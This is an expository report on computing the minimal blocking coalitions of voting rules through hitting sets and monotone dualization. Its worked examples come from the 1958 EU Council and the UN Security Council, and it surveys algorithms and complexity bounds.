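When a paper does not make its definition clear, readers can tell which one it uses by whether it treats the coalition of all players as blocking. That coalition always blocks in the broad sense and never in the narrow sense. Papers also differ in what they mean by "losing". Sozański uses the word only for coalitions whose complement wins, so that every coalition is winning, blocking or losing. More commonly, and in this report, a losing coalition is any coalition that does not win, so a narrow blocking coalition is also a losing one.

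## How to compute the minimal blocking coalitions

One can find a body's blocking coalitions from its list of minimal winning coalitions, without testing every possible coalition. A coalition blocks if everyone outside it, voting together, would lose, so the direct method is to test every complement. The 1958 Council has only 64 coalitions to test, but a council of 27 states has more than 134 million.

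### The hitting-set theorem

**Theorem.** A coalition blocks exactly when it shares at least one member with every minimal winning coalition.

*Proof.* Suppose a coalition B shares no member with some minimal winning coalition W. Then the complement of B contains W, so it wins by monotonicity, and B does not block. Conversely, suppose B does not block. Then its complement wins and so contains a minimal winning coalition, which shares no member with B.

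A set that shares a member with every set on a list is a *hitting set* of the list. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the list of minimal winning coalitions.

In the four-player game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, player 2 is in both, so {2} blocks. A blocking coalition without player 2 must include player 1, to share a member with {1, 2}, and player 3 or 4, to share a member with {2, 3, 4}. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}.

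The theorem also gives a quick way to check whether a blocking coalition is minimal. It is minimal if each member belongs to some minimal winning coalition that contains nobody else from the blocking coalition. A member who belongs to no such winning coalition can leave, and the others will still block. In {1, 3}, player 1 is needed to block {1, 2} and player 3 is needed to block {2, 3, 4}, so {1, 3} is minimal.

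Mathematicians know the same fact from hypergraph theory. A hypergraph is a set of points with a list of subsets called edges, and a *transversal* is a hitting set of the edges. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) collects versions of the problem from fault diagnosis, drug development and Sudoku, where a search for hitting sets helped prove that no valid puzzle has only 16 clues. Programs written for any of these purposes will also find blocking coalitions.

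In logic, the theorem is a statement about monotone Boolean functions, which are functions of yes-or-no variables built from "and" and "or" alone. Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, writes it as an equation between two formulas. For a voting rule, let xᵢ be 1 if player i votes no and 0 if player i votes yes. Then

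⋀_W ⋁_{i∈W} xᵢ = ⋁_B ⋀_{i∈B} xᵢ,

where ⋀ means "and", ⋁ means "or", W runs over the minimal winning coalitions and B over the minimal blocking ones. Each side equals 1 exactly when the proposal fails. On the left, every minimal winning coalition has a member who votes no. On the right, all the members of some minimal blocking coalition vote no.

Writing down the left side is easy, as Eiter, Makino and Gottlob (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization*, explain, because one only has to exchange "and" and "or" in the original rule. The work lies in multiplying it out to get the right side. For the 1958 Council, the left side is

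(F or G or I) and (F or G or B or N) and (F or I or B or N) and (G or I or B or N).

Choosing one state from each bracket gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations. Almost all of them are repeats or contain a smaller combination, so it is better to delete the redundant sets along the way.

### Berge's method

The usual way to do this by hand takes its name from the mathematician Claude Berge, who included it in a 1984 book on hypergraphs, although Eiter and colleagues note that it had appeared earlier. It processes the minimal winning coalitions one at a time:

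1. Take any minimal winning coalition and write down each of its members as a separate set.
2. Take another minimal winning coalition, W. Keep every set that already contains a member of W.
3. Replace each remaining set with several larger ones, by adding each member of W in turn.
4. Delete any of these larger sets that contains a set kept in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no winning coalitions are left.

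After each round, the list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the winning coalitions processed so far. To see that none is missed, suppose this was true before W was processed, and let H be a minimal hitting set of the coalitions up to and including W. H contains some set A from the old list. If A hits W, then H equals A because H is minimal. Otherwise H also contains some member x of W. A with x added hits every coalition so far, so H equals that set, again because H is minimal.

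Step 4 is also enough to remove every redundant set, because no new set strictly contains another. Each new set has exactly one member of W, the player added to it. If one new set contained another, both would have the same added player. The old sets they were built from would then be identical, since no set on the old list contains another, and so the two new sets would be identical too.

The table shows the calculation for the 1958 Council.

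| Winning coalition | Sets kept | Set extended | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGI | | | F, G, I |
| FGBN | F, G | I | F, G, IB, IN |
| FIBN | F, IB, IN | G | F, GI, GB, GN, IB, IN |
| GIBN | GI, GB, GN, IB, IN | F | FG, FI, GI, FB, FN, GB, GN, IB, IN |

In the FGBN row, France and Germany already belong to the new coalition, but Italy does not. Extending I gives IF, IG, IB and IN. The first two contain F and G, which are already on the list, so of the four only IB and IN remain.

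France alone can block every coalition until the last row, because GIBN is the only minimal winning coalition without France. The final list has nine pairs, each made up of two large states or one large state with either Belgium or the Netherlands. Belgium and the Netherlands can't block together because France, Germany and Italy can pass a proposal without them. Luxembourg is in no minimal winning coalition, so it can't be in a minimal blocking coalition either.

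### Running the method backwards

The dual of the dual is the original game, so applying the method to the nine pairs should return the four minimal winning coalitions:

| Pair | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| FG | F, G |
| FI | F, GI |
| GI | FG, FI, GI |
| FB | FG, FI, GIB |
| FN | FG, FI, GIBN |
| GB | FG, FIB, GIBN |
| GN | FG, FIBN, GIBN |
| IB | FGI, FGB, FIBN, GIBN |
| IN | FGI, FGBN, FIBN, GIBN |

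This check is worth doing every time. If the blocking list has no redundant sets and the return calculation is correct, getting the original list back proves that the blocking list is correct.

However, this check cannot show that the original list was right. If someone forgot GIBN, the method would give F, GI, GB, GN, IB and IN, and applying it again to those sets would return FGI, FGBN and FIBN, exactly as entered. Finding missing sets requires going back to the voting rule. Redundant sets are easier to catch, because applying the operation twice returns only the minimal sets of the original list, as Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona state. A superfluous FGIB would therefore disappear.

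Some quick checks catch many mistakes without computing the winning coalitions back from the blocking ones. Every set on one list must share a member with every set on the other, and the same players must appear in both lists. No minimal blocking coalition can have more members than there are minimal winning coalitions, because each member must belong to a minimal winning coalition that contains no other member of the blocking coalition. The same is true with the two lists exchanged. In the 1958 Council, the largest minimal blocking coalition has two members and there are four minimal winning coalitions, while the largest minimal winning coalition has four members and there are nine minimal blocking coalitions.

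### Saving work by hand

The order in which the winning coalitions are processed can make the intermediate lists much longer without changing the final one. Eiter and colleagues give an example that amounts to a committee of n members in which any two can pass a proposal. Blocking takes n − 1 members, so the final list has n sets. If the first pairs processed have no members in common, each one doubles the list, which for 20 members reaches 1,024 sets before shrinking to 20. Processing all of member 1's pairs, then the rest of member 2's, and so on, keeps the list at 20 sets or fewer. However, Elbassioni constructs inputs for which every order produces very long intermediate lists.

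Combining players who belong to exactly the same minimal winning coalitions also saves work. Belgium and the Netherlands are such a pair in the 1958 Council. Writing X for the two together turns the winning list into FGI, FGX, FIX and GIX, and the minimal blocking coalitions are the six pairs from F, G, I and X. Replacing X with either B or N in the three pairs that contain it gives the nine pairs again. A minimal blocking coalition never contains both states, because they belong to the same minimal winning coalitions. France and Germany have equal votes but cannot be combined, since France belongs to FIBN and Germany does not.

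One can also choose a player and look separately for blocking coalitions with and without that player. In the 1958 Council, a blocking coalition that includes France only has to hit GIBN, which gives FG, FI, FB and FN. One without France has to hit GI, GBN, IBN and GIBN, which are the four minimal winning coalitions after removing F. This gives GI, GB, GN, IB and IN. In other games, a set that includes the chosen player may contain a set from the other half, and one then has to delete the larger set.

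### Weighted rules

A rule with whole-number weights needs none of this. Let T be the total weight, q the quota and w(S) the weight of a coalition S. The coalition blocks if the rest of the players have at most q − 1, so

T − w(S) ≤ q − 1, or equivalently w(S) ≥ T − q + 1.

The dual game therefore has the same weights and a quota of T − q + 1, as Freixas and Kurz (2018) state in *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*. For the 1958 Council, the quota is 17 − 12 + 1 = 6. The search for minimal winning coalitions, from heaviest player to lightest, works for [6; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] just as it does for the original rule. It finds the same nine pairs as Berge's method and is a good independent check on them.

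The 1 in T − q + 1 is easy to forget. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have 17 − 12 = 5 votes together, but they can't block because the other three states have exactly the 12 votes needed to pass a proposal. If the weights are not whole numbers, a coalition can block when its weight is *more than* T − q. In the present EU Council, passing takes at least 65% of the population, so blocking by population takes more than 35%.

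Governments have used the whole-number formula for decades. A written answer to the House of Lords in Hansard (1987), the official record of the British Parliament, gives a total of 76 votes in the Council, with 54 needed to carry a measure and 23 to block it. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table on a University of Luxembourg website, covers eight versions of the weights between 1958 and 2007, and the blocking minority equals T − q + 1 in all eight. (The table gives the 1958 blocking minority as 33.3% of the votes, but 6 out of 17 is 35.3%.)

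### Compound rules

Duality swaps "and" with "or", so it also swaps the procedures for combining lists. To find the blocking coalitions, we merge the two lists for an "and" rule and form unions for an "or" rule, then make the same deletions as for winning coalitions.

The procedure for "or" rules explains why Berge's method works. Each minimal winning coalition is like a small rule under which all members must agree, so any one of them can block it. The whole game joins these rules with "or", and each round of the method adds one more rule.

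Suppose again that four players pass a proposal if players 1 and 2 both agree, or if any three players agree. The minimal blocking coalitions are {1} and {2} for the first condition, and all six pairs for the second. Combining each coalition from the first list with each from the second, then deleting any union that contains a smaller one, leaves {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The pair {3, 4} does not block, because players 1 and 2 can pass a proposal without it.

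On a strict reading of the Charter, the UN Security Council's rule is an "and" rule. Any permanent member alone can block the requirement that all five agree. Blocking the requirement of nine votes takes 15 − 9 + 1 = 7 members, and there are 6,435 groups of seven. Merging the lists removes every group that includes a permanent member, which leaves seven of the ten elected members. There are 120 ways to choose them, so the complete list has 125 minimal blocking coalitions:

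- each of the five permanent members alone
- any seven elected members

Weights of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each elected member, with a quota of 39, give the same answer. The weights total 45, so a coalition needs a weight of at least 45 − 39 + 1 = 7 to block, which is one permanent member or seven elected ones.

The calculation is just as easy to reverse. A coalition that shares a member with each of the 125 minimal blocking coalitions must include every permanent member and leave out at most six elected ones, so it needs at least four elected members. The minimal coalitions of this kind have exactly four, and they are the original 210 minimal winning coalitions.

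In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not veto a resolution, so some of the deleted groups must be restored. Any seven members can stop a resolution by abstaining, because at most eight yes votes remain. For example, China, France and five elected members could block one this way without either permanent member casting a veto.

Compound rules can also give a player a role that weights alone do not. Without a Commission proposal, the 1958 Council needed 12 votes from at least four states, so a coalition could block a measure with either 6 votes or 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 states. Of the 20 groups of three states, all but Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg contain one of the nine pairs with at least 6 votes. These three had only 5 votes together, but they could block a measure because only three other states remained to support it. The nine pairs and this group make up the ten minimal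 blocking coalitions, and this group is the only one that includes Luxembourg.

A published "blocking minority" may cover only part of a compound rule. The CVCE table lists a blocking minority of 91 votes out of 345 for its final set of weights, from 2007. But a Commission proposal also needed a majority of the 27 states, so any 14 states could block it, however few votes they held. Any state could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62% of the EU's population, which allowed states with more than 38% to block.

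### Choosing an algorithm for longer lists

Lists with hundreds of sets call for software. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona survey about twenty algorithms and group most of them into four families. The survey is now ten years old, but *Polynomial-time satisfiability for a special case of Positive∧Negative* (2026) still recommends it. In terms of voting rules, the families work as follows:

| Family | How it works | When to use it |
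|---|---|---|
| Set iteration | Adds one winning coalition at a time, as in Berge's method | By hand, or for short lists |
| Divide and conquer | Splits the winning list into parts, solves each and combines the results | For the fastest complete list, if there is enough memory |
| Buildup | Builds each blocking coalition one player at a time | For very long lists, or to find only the small blocking coalitions |
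| Full cover | Finds groups of players such that each winning coalition lies inside one group, then solves the groups separately | For theoretical work on parallel computing |

The recommendations for the middle two families depend on particular programs. Among the divide-and-conquer methods, the fastest was HTC-BDD, which Takahisa Toda published in 2013. It stores the lists in compressed form and can count the minimal hitting sets without writing them out, but it often ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes of it. The best buildup methods were MMCS and RS, by Keisuke Murakami and Takeaki Uno. Both methods extend a set only while each of its members is the only one to hit some set on the input list, so they never need to store a long intermediate list.

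On a list of 27,503 sets from the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 275,914 minimal hitting sets, HTC-BDD took 14 seconds and MMCS took 157. Berge's method did not finish within the one-hour limit. On a list of only 266 sets, Berge's method took 53 seconds and MMCS took less than a tenth of a second. The full-cover program did not finish either task.

Sometimes the complete list is too long for any method to produce. One list of 534 sets had about 129 million minimal hitting sets, and none of the programs could find them all. A parallel version of MMCS took about a second to find the 26,436 with at most seven members. For a large voting body, it is often sensible to limit the size of the coalitions in this way, because the smallest blocking coalitions are usually the ones that matter in negotiations.

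These tests used biological networks and accident records, so the exact rankings may not hold for voting rules. For a weighted rule, changing the quota and searching again makes more sense than using any of these programs.

### Testing the finished lists

With both lists complete, one can tell whether a game is proper, strong or self-dual by comparing sets.

**A game is proper exactly when every two minimal winning coalitions share a member.** If two disjoint coalitions win, each contains a minimal winning coalition, and those two are also disjoint. Polyméris and Riquelme point out that properness is therefore easy to check from the list of minimal winning coalitions alone.

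**A game is strong exactly when every two minimal blocking coalitions share a member.** If a game is not strong, some coalition and its complement both lose. Both therefore block, so they contain disjoint minimal blocking coalitions. Conversely, suppose A and B are disjoint blocking coalitions. The complement of B loses because B blocks, and it contains A, so A loses. The complement of A also loses because A blocks, so the game is not strong.

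A game is self-dual exactly when its list of minimal winning coalitions is the same as its list of minimal blocking coalitions, because the first list determines the game and the second determines its dual.

The table shows that every combination of proper and strong is possible:

| Game | Minimal winning | Minimal blocking | Proper | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties, any two pass | AB, AC, BC | AB, AC, BC | yes | yes |
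| 1958 Council, Commission proposal | FGI, FGBN, FIBN, GIBN | the nine pairs | yes | no |
| Four members, any two pass | 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34 | 123, 124, 134, 234 | no | yes |
| Four players, one of 1 and 2 with one of 3 and 4 | 13, 14, 23, 24 | 12, 34 | no | no |

The 1958 Council fails the test for a strong game because FG and IB, for example, are disjoint blocking coalitions.

For whole-number weights, a faster test sometimes works. If q = T − q + 1, the game and its dual have the same quota, so the game is self-dual. For example, [5; 4, 3, 2] is self-dual because 9 − 5 + 1 = 5. But a game can be self-dual even if the quotas differ. Doubling the weights and the quota gives [10; 8, 6, 4], whose dual has a quota of 9. No coalition weighs exactly 9, so both quotas produce the same winning coalitions. In such cases, you have to compare the lists to see that the game is self-dual.

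## How fast the computation grows and which rules are easy

Listing a body's minimal blocking coalitions can be slow for two reasons. The list may be too long for any method to produce quickly, or the search may take a long time even relative to the combined length of the lists of minimal winning and minimal blocking coalitions.

### When the answer itself is huge

Polyméris and Riquelme give an example of a short winning list with a very long blocking list. Suppose 2m players form m separate pairs, and a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it. The minimal winning coalitions are the m pairs themselves. A minimal blocking coalition contains exactly one member of each pair, so there are 2ᵐ of them. Twenty pairs have 1,048,576 minimal blocking coalitions, and fifty have about 10¹⁵.

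This game is improper because two pairs could pass contradictory proposals, but the list can be just as long in a proper game. If a chair must also agree to every proposal, any two winning coalitions share the chair, so the game is proper. Its minimal blocking coalitions are the chair alone and the same 2ᵐ groups.

Computer scientists therefore measure running time against N, the combined size of the input and the output. An algorithm is *output-polynomial* if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of N, such as N³. The pairs are an easy case by this standard, because Berge's method doubles the list with each pair it processes, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one.

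### The best known algorithm

In 1996, Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published two algorithms, A and B, that test whether a proposed blocking list is complete. Repeating such a test is enough to compute the list. One starts with an empty list and adds a missing coalition after each test until none is missing. Elbassioni notes that this takes one more test than there are minimal blocking coalitions.

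Algorithm A chooses a player and splits the test into two smaller ones, much like the separate searches for blocking coalitions with and without France. Algorithm B can also use the result of one smaller test to simplify the rest of the work. It takes at most

N^O(log N / log log N)

steps, where the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, confirm that this is still the best known bound for lists in general.

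Running times like this are *quasi-polynomial*, which means that the exponent grows very slowly with N. Ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion. An exponential algorithm that took 2ᴺ steps would already be hopeless at N = 100.

### Why a polynomial algorithm probably does not exist

Whether an output-polynomial algorithm exists has been an open question for decades. In 2002, *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* described it as open for more than 20 years. Homan, Khlystun and colleagues still called it open in December 2025 in *Space efficient implementation of hypergraph dualization in the D-basis algorithm*, as did Mary in February 2026 in *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension*.

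These statements are out of date. In October 2026, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that no output-polynomial algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, which the three researchers then reconstructed and revised.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a standard assumption about 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes every clause true. Each clause has at most three terms, as in "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in n. Known algorithms improve on 2ⁿ, but the hypothesis rules out any that takes, for example, 2^√n steps.

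The proof turns a formula into a list of sets and an incomplete list of their minimal hitting sets, so that finding a missing set means finding a solution to the formula:

1. Divide the variables into k blocks. For each block, create one player for every way of making its variables true or false. A set with one player from each block then represents a choice for the whole formula.
2. Make each block a set to hit. For each clause, add the set of players whose choices make that clause true. If every block has a single variable, "x or y or not z" becomes the set {x true, y true, z false}. A set with one player from each block now hits everything exactly when it satisfies the formula.
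3. Replace each of these sets with many larger ones, so that every minimal hitting set with two players from the same block is small. Its size is at most 2t, where t is a number chosen so that 2t is less than k.
4. List all the minimal hitting sets with at most 2t members.

A solution to the formula is a minimal hitting set with k members, so it is too large for the list in step 4. All other minimal hitting sets are on the list, so the list is complete exactly when the formula has no solution.

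Step 3 is necessary because a hitting set could otherwise contain both "x true" and "x false", and there might be too many such sets to list. Kobayashi and colleagues label the players in each block with different polynomials of degree less than t. Any two of these polynomials agree at no more than t − 1 points. The larger sets are constructed using this fact, so that any two players from one block hit all of them except those built from at most t − 1 of the originals. Two more players are enough to deal with each exception, so at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t players are needed.

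The two lists have a total size of 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), which is far less than 2ⁿ for large n. A polynomial test for completeness would therefore solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. The same calculation rules out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √(log N / log log N). This is the square root of the exponent in Fredman and Khachiyan's bound, so under the hypothesis a faster algorithm could still exist, but not a polynomial one.

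Nobody yet knows whether the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP would be enough. (P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no polynomial algorithm.) The usual kind of hardness proof is unlikely to work, because it would imply that every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Limits of particular algorithms

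Elbassioni proves lower bounds without any unproved assumption, but only for particular algorithms. The table gives the worst-case exponent of N, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|
| Fredman–Khachiyan A | (log N)² | log N |
| Fredman–Khachiyan B | log N / log log N | √(log N / log log N) |

None of these exponents is constant, so neither algorithm is polynomial. The lower bound for B also applies to Berge's method, whatever order it processes the sets in. In the hard examples, whichever set comes last, a huge number of the minimal hitting sets for the other sets contain no member of it, so the list is always very long just before the final step.

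The hard examples for Algorithm A begin with a rule under which either of two players can pass a proposal. Each later rule uses four copies of the previous one, with different players, and passes a proposal if the first two copies or the last two both pass it. With eight players, this gives two copies of the four-player game that needs one of players 1 and 2 and one of players 3 and 4. Elbassioni's formulas give these figures for the next three rules:

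| Players | Minimal winning coalitions | Minimal blocking coalitions | Calls that Algorithm A makes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 64 | 14 |
| 128 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 88,574 |
| 512 | about 2.1 billion | about 1.1 billion | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

A call is one use of the procedure on the original problem or a smaller one. The bound is weak for the first two rules and becomes prohibitive only when the lists already contain billions of coalitions. It counts repeated subproblems separately, so it doesn't apply to a program that reuses their answers.

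### Testing a rule from its winning list

With both lists available, it is easy to test whether a game is proper, strong or self-dual. Polyméris and Riquelme compare the difficulty of these tests when only the minimal winning coalitions are available:

| Property | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Proper | polynomial |
| Strong | coNP-complete |
| Self-dual | quasi-polynomial |

The Security Council has 210 minimal winning coalitions, so testing whether the game is proper by checking every pair takes 21,945 comparisons. No comparisons are needed if one notices that every coalition contains the five permanent members, so any two must overlap.

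A game is not strong if one can divide the players into two sides so that every minimal winning coalition has members on both. Such a division is easy to check but can be hard to find. Testing whether a game is strong is *coNP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem in which a "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. The test therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

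Self-duality is easier to test than strongness, even though a self-dual game must be both proper and strong. This is because one can first check whether the game is proper and stop if it is not. For proper games, testing strongness takes only quasi-polynomial time. Freixas, Molinero, Olsen and Serna conjectured in 2011 that testing self-duality is coNP-complete, but Polyméris and Riquelme consider this very unlikely because the test runs in quasi-polynomial time.

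The new lower bound also applies to self-duality. To see why, take a game with a list of minimal winning coalitions and a proposed list of minimal blocking coalitions. Add two players, y and z, and let a proposal pass in the new game if it has the support of:

- both y and z
- y and all the members of some coalition on the winning list
- z and all the members of some coalition on the proposed blocking list

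If f and g are the rules that the two lists define, the new rule is "(y and z) or (y and f) or (z and g)". *A polynomial quantum computing algorithm for solving the dualization problem* (2023) uses this construction to reduce the comparison of two lists to a self-duality test. (The lower bounds here are for ordinary computers, not quantum ones.)

The new game is self-dual exactly when the proposed list is correct. In a self-dual game, reversing every vote always reverses the result. When y and z vote the same way, they decide the result together, so reversing every vote reverses it. Suppose instead that y votes yes, z votes no, and S is the coalition of original players who vote yes. The proposal passes if S wins in the original game. If everyone reverses their vote, it passes if the complement of S contains a set on the proposed list. For every S, the proposal must pass in exactly one of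 these two votes, so the coalitions that contain a set on the proposed list must be exactly the blocking coalitions.

For the 1958 Council, the construction gives a game with eight players and 4 + 9 + 1 = 14 minimal winning coalitions. If someone left the pair of Italy and the Netherlands off the list of minimal blocking coalitions, the new game would no longer be self-dual, because neither side would win when y, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg opposed z, Italy and the Netherlands.

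The new list has only one more set than the two original lists combined. A polynomial test for self-duality would therefore give a polynomial test for completeness, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis excludes. Testing self-duality is also no harder than comparing two lists, because it only requires comparing the winning list with itself. *Achieving New Upper Bounds for the Hypergraph Duality Problem through Logic* (2014) also reports that the two problems have the same complexity.

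### Players ranked by influence

The problem is much easier when one can rank the players by influence. Player i ranks at least as high as player j if replacing j with i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Every weighted game has such a ranking, because a heavier player can always replace a lighter one. Some games that aren't weighted also have one.

For these games, Polyméris and Riquelme report that the number of minimal blocking coalitions is at most

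(number of players × number of minimal winning coalitions) + 1,

and that existing algorithms can generate them in linear time. A simple method shows why the list stays short. Put the players in order of influence, with ties in any order. For each minimal winning coalition W and each member j of W, form the set made up of j and every higher-ranked player outside W. Then delete repeats and any sets that do not block.

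For the 1958 Council, FGBN gives four sets. Choosing N gives IN, choosing B gives IB, and choosing G or F gives that state alone. The four minimal winning coalitions give 15 sets in total. Six of these are single states, which do not block, and the other nine are the blocking pairs.

To show that the method finds every minimal blocking coalition, let C be one and j its lowest-ranked member. C no longer blocks without j, so the players outside C would win if j joined them. We remove players from this winning coalition, lowest-ranked first, until the next removal would make it lose. We stop at j or earlier. The lowest-ranked remaining member is critical, so every higher-ranked member is too, and the result is a minimal winning coalition W. We have removed no player ranked above j, so C consists of j and the higher-ranked players outside W.

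Every set the method keeps is also minimal. If j leaves, the players outside the set include all of W, so they win. If a higher-ranked member leaves, the players outside gain someone at least as influential as j, so they also win.

These results assume that the input is the full winning list. A ranked game often has a much shorter description, and the work can grow exponentially with the length of that description. For example, if any 10 of 20 players can pass a proposal, two numbers describe the rule, but there are 184,756 minimal winning coalitions.

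Polyméris and Riquelme note that testing whether a weighted game is strong is coNP-complete if the input is only the weights and quota. Suppose the weights are whole numbers with an even total T, and the quota is T/2 + 1. The game is strong unless some coalition has exactly half the total weight. Checking for such a coalition is a well-known hard problem when the weights have many digits, but it is easy when they are as small as the seat counts in a parliament, because a computer can keep track of every total a coalition can reach.

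### Small sets and bounded VC-dimension

If every minimal winning coalition has at most r members, for some fixed r, known algorithms can find the minimal blocking coalitions in *incremental polynomial* time, even if the players can't be ranked. That is, the time to find the first i coalitions is at most a polynomial in i and the input size.

Mary extends this result to lists of bounded *VC-dimension*, a measure of how varied the sets on a list are. A list *shatters* a group of players if, for every subset of the group, including the empty one, some set on the list contains the players in that subset and no others from the group. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest shattered group.

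The 1958 winning list has VC-dimension 1. France is in some minimal winning coalitions but not in others, so the set containing only France is shattered. No pair of countries is shattered; Belgium and the Netherlands, for example, appear together or not at all. The list of disjoint pairs also has VC-dimension 1 if there are at least two pairs, although its blocking list is exponentially long.

When the VC-dimension is less than k, Mary's algorithm looks for a missing set in two steps. It first checks, for each group of k players, whether a missing set could intersect the group in a way that no known set does. Any other missing set must intersect every group of k players in the same way as some known set. With n players, only about nᵏ sets meet this condition, so the algorithm can try them all. The method works if either the winning list or the blocking list has bounded VC-dimension.

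This covers many cases that researchers had treated separately, including lists of small sets, lists in which each player belongs to only a few sets, and lists in which any two sets share only a few members. It does not cover all ranked games. For example, if any m of 2m players can pass a proposal, the VC-dimension is m, but the ranking still makes the problem easy.

The exponents in these running times increase with the size of the sets. Mary (2026) proves in *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* that some increase is unavoidable if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Roughly, the hypothesis is that as the clauses in a formula get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices.

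If the sets have up to 2t members, where t is at least 2, the total time to list all Q minimal hitting sets must grow roughly as fast as Qᵗ in the worst case. For sets of up to four members, this rules out *polynomial delay*, where the wait between results depends only on the size of the input. Algorithms with polynomial delay exist for pairs, but whether they exist for sets of three is still unknown.

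### What this means for real voting bodies

The worst cases are unlikely to matter for most real voting rules. Ley and Merkert observe that most rules used in practice are weighted, so their players can be ranked. The EU Council's rule is not weighted, but its member states can still be ranked by population.

Kurz and Napel find 7,179,233 maximal losing coalitions in the 28-member Council of 2014. The complement of each one is a minimal blocking coalition, so there are slightly fewer minimal blocking coalitions than minimal winning coalitions (8,248,125). The general bound for ranked games is nearly 231 million. Ley and Merkert report that a computer can go through all the minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions in reasonable time, using exact population figures.

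The ranking also allows a much shorter description of the Council's rule. Kurz and Napel count only 60,607 minimal winning coalitions that would lose if any member were replaced by a less populous state outside the coalition. Replacing members of these with more populous states and adding members produces all the other winning coalitions.

Rules that require majorities in two separate chambers may have no overall ranking of members, because a member of one chamber cannot replace a member of the other. If members of the same chamber have equal votes, however, the number of supporters in each chamber determines the result, so it isn't necessary to list every coalition.

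Even without these shortcuts, programs usually run much faster than their theoretical upper bounds. Elbassioni cites five studies, published between 2006 and 2024, in which this was true of both of Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms. The simpler one, Algorithm A, did particularly well, even though its upper bound is worse.

Memory can be a more immediate problem than time, but storing the whole list is often unnecessary. Homan and colleagues use a method called Reverse Search in a data-analysis program that only has to count how often each item appears in the minimal hitting sets. The program updates its totals each time it finds a set, then discards the set. The same approach would work for a voting body with too many minimal blocking coalitions to store.

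## How to find the players who can change the outcome

Once both lists are complete, one can see which players the rule allows to affect a result and which have an unusual amount of power. Four types of player are easy to recognise:

- A *dummy* is never critical, so a dummy's vote never changes the result.
- A *vetoer* belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes without that player.
- A *passer* wins alone, so everything that player supports passes.
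- A *dictator* is both a vetoer and a passer, so the result always matches the dictator's vote.

The table shows where each type appears on the two lists.

| Player | Minimal winning coalitions | Minimal blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | in none of them | in none of them |
| Vetoer | in all of them | forms one alone |
| Passer | forms one alone | in all of them |
| Dictator | forms the only one | forms the only one |

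Each entry works in both directions, so a player in every minimal winning coalition must be a vetoer.

Aziz (2008) shows in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* that finding dummies and vetoers from the winning list takes time proportional to the length of the list. Vetoers and passers are also easy to find from only the weights and the quota. A player is a vetoer if the others' combined weight falls short of the quota, and a passer if the player's own weight reaches it. Finding the dummies from the weights and quota, however, is NP-hard, so no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. The difficulty arises only when the weights have many digits, as it does when testing whether a weighted game is strong.

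### Proving the table

A vetoer is a player who belongs to every winning coalition. To find the vetoers, it is enough to check the minimal winning coalitions, because every winning coalition contains a minimal one, so a player who is in all the minimal ones is in all the others too. By the hitting-set theorem, the vetoers are also the players who can block alone. Each of them forms a minimal blocking coalition, because the empty coalition does not block.

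A passer is a player who wins alone. The passer's one-member coalition is a minimal winning coalition because the empty coalition loses. Every blocking coalition must share a member with it, so the passer is in every minimal blocking coalition. Conversely, a player who is in every minimal blocking coalition wins alone, because a coalition wins if it shares a member with every minimal blocking coalition.

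If there is a dictator, the only minimal winning coalition is the dictator alone, because every minimal winning coalition includes the dictator and none contains another. The same argument applies to the blocking list. Conversely, if the only set on either list is a single player, that player is a dictator. The player is in every set on the list and also forms one alone, and so is both a vetoer and a passer. Everyone else is a dummy because they are in no set on the list.

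The table also shows why a vetoer and a passer in the same game must be the same player. A vetoer is in every minimal winning coalition, including the one the passer forms alone.

In a proper game, every two winning coalitions share a member, so a passer, who wins alone, belongs to every winning coalition and is a dictator. This is why many real bodies have vetoers but hardly any have passers. In a strong game, every blocking coalition wins, so a vetoer, who blocks alone, also wins alone and is a dictator.

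If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, changing the quota gives examples of all four types. At quota 2, A and B are passers and C is a dummy. At quota 6, which gives the dual game, A and B are vetoers and C is still a dummy. At quota 4, A is a dictator.

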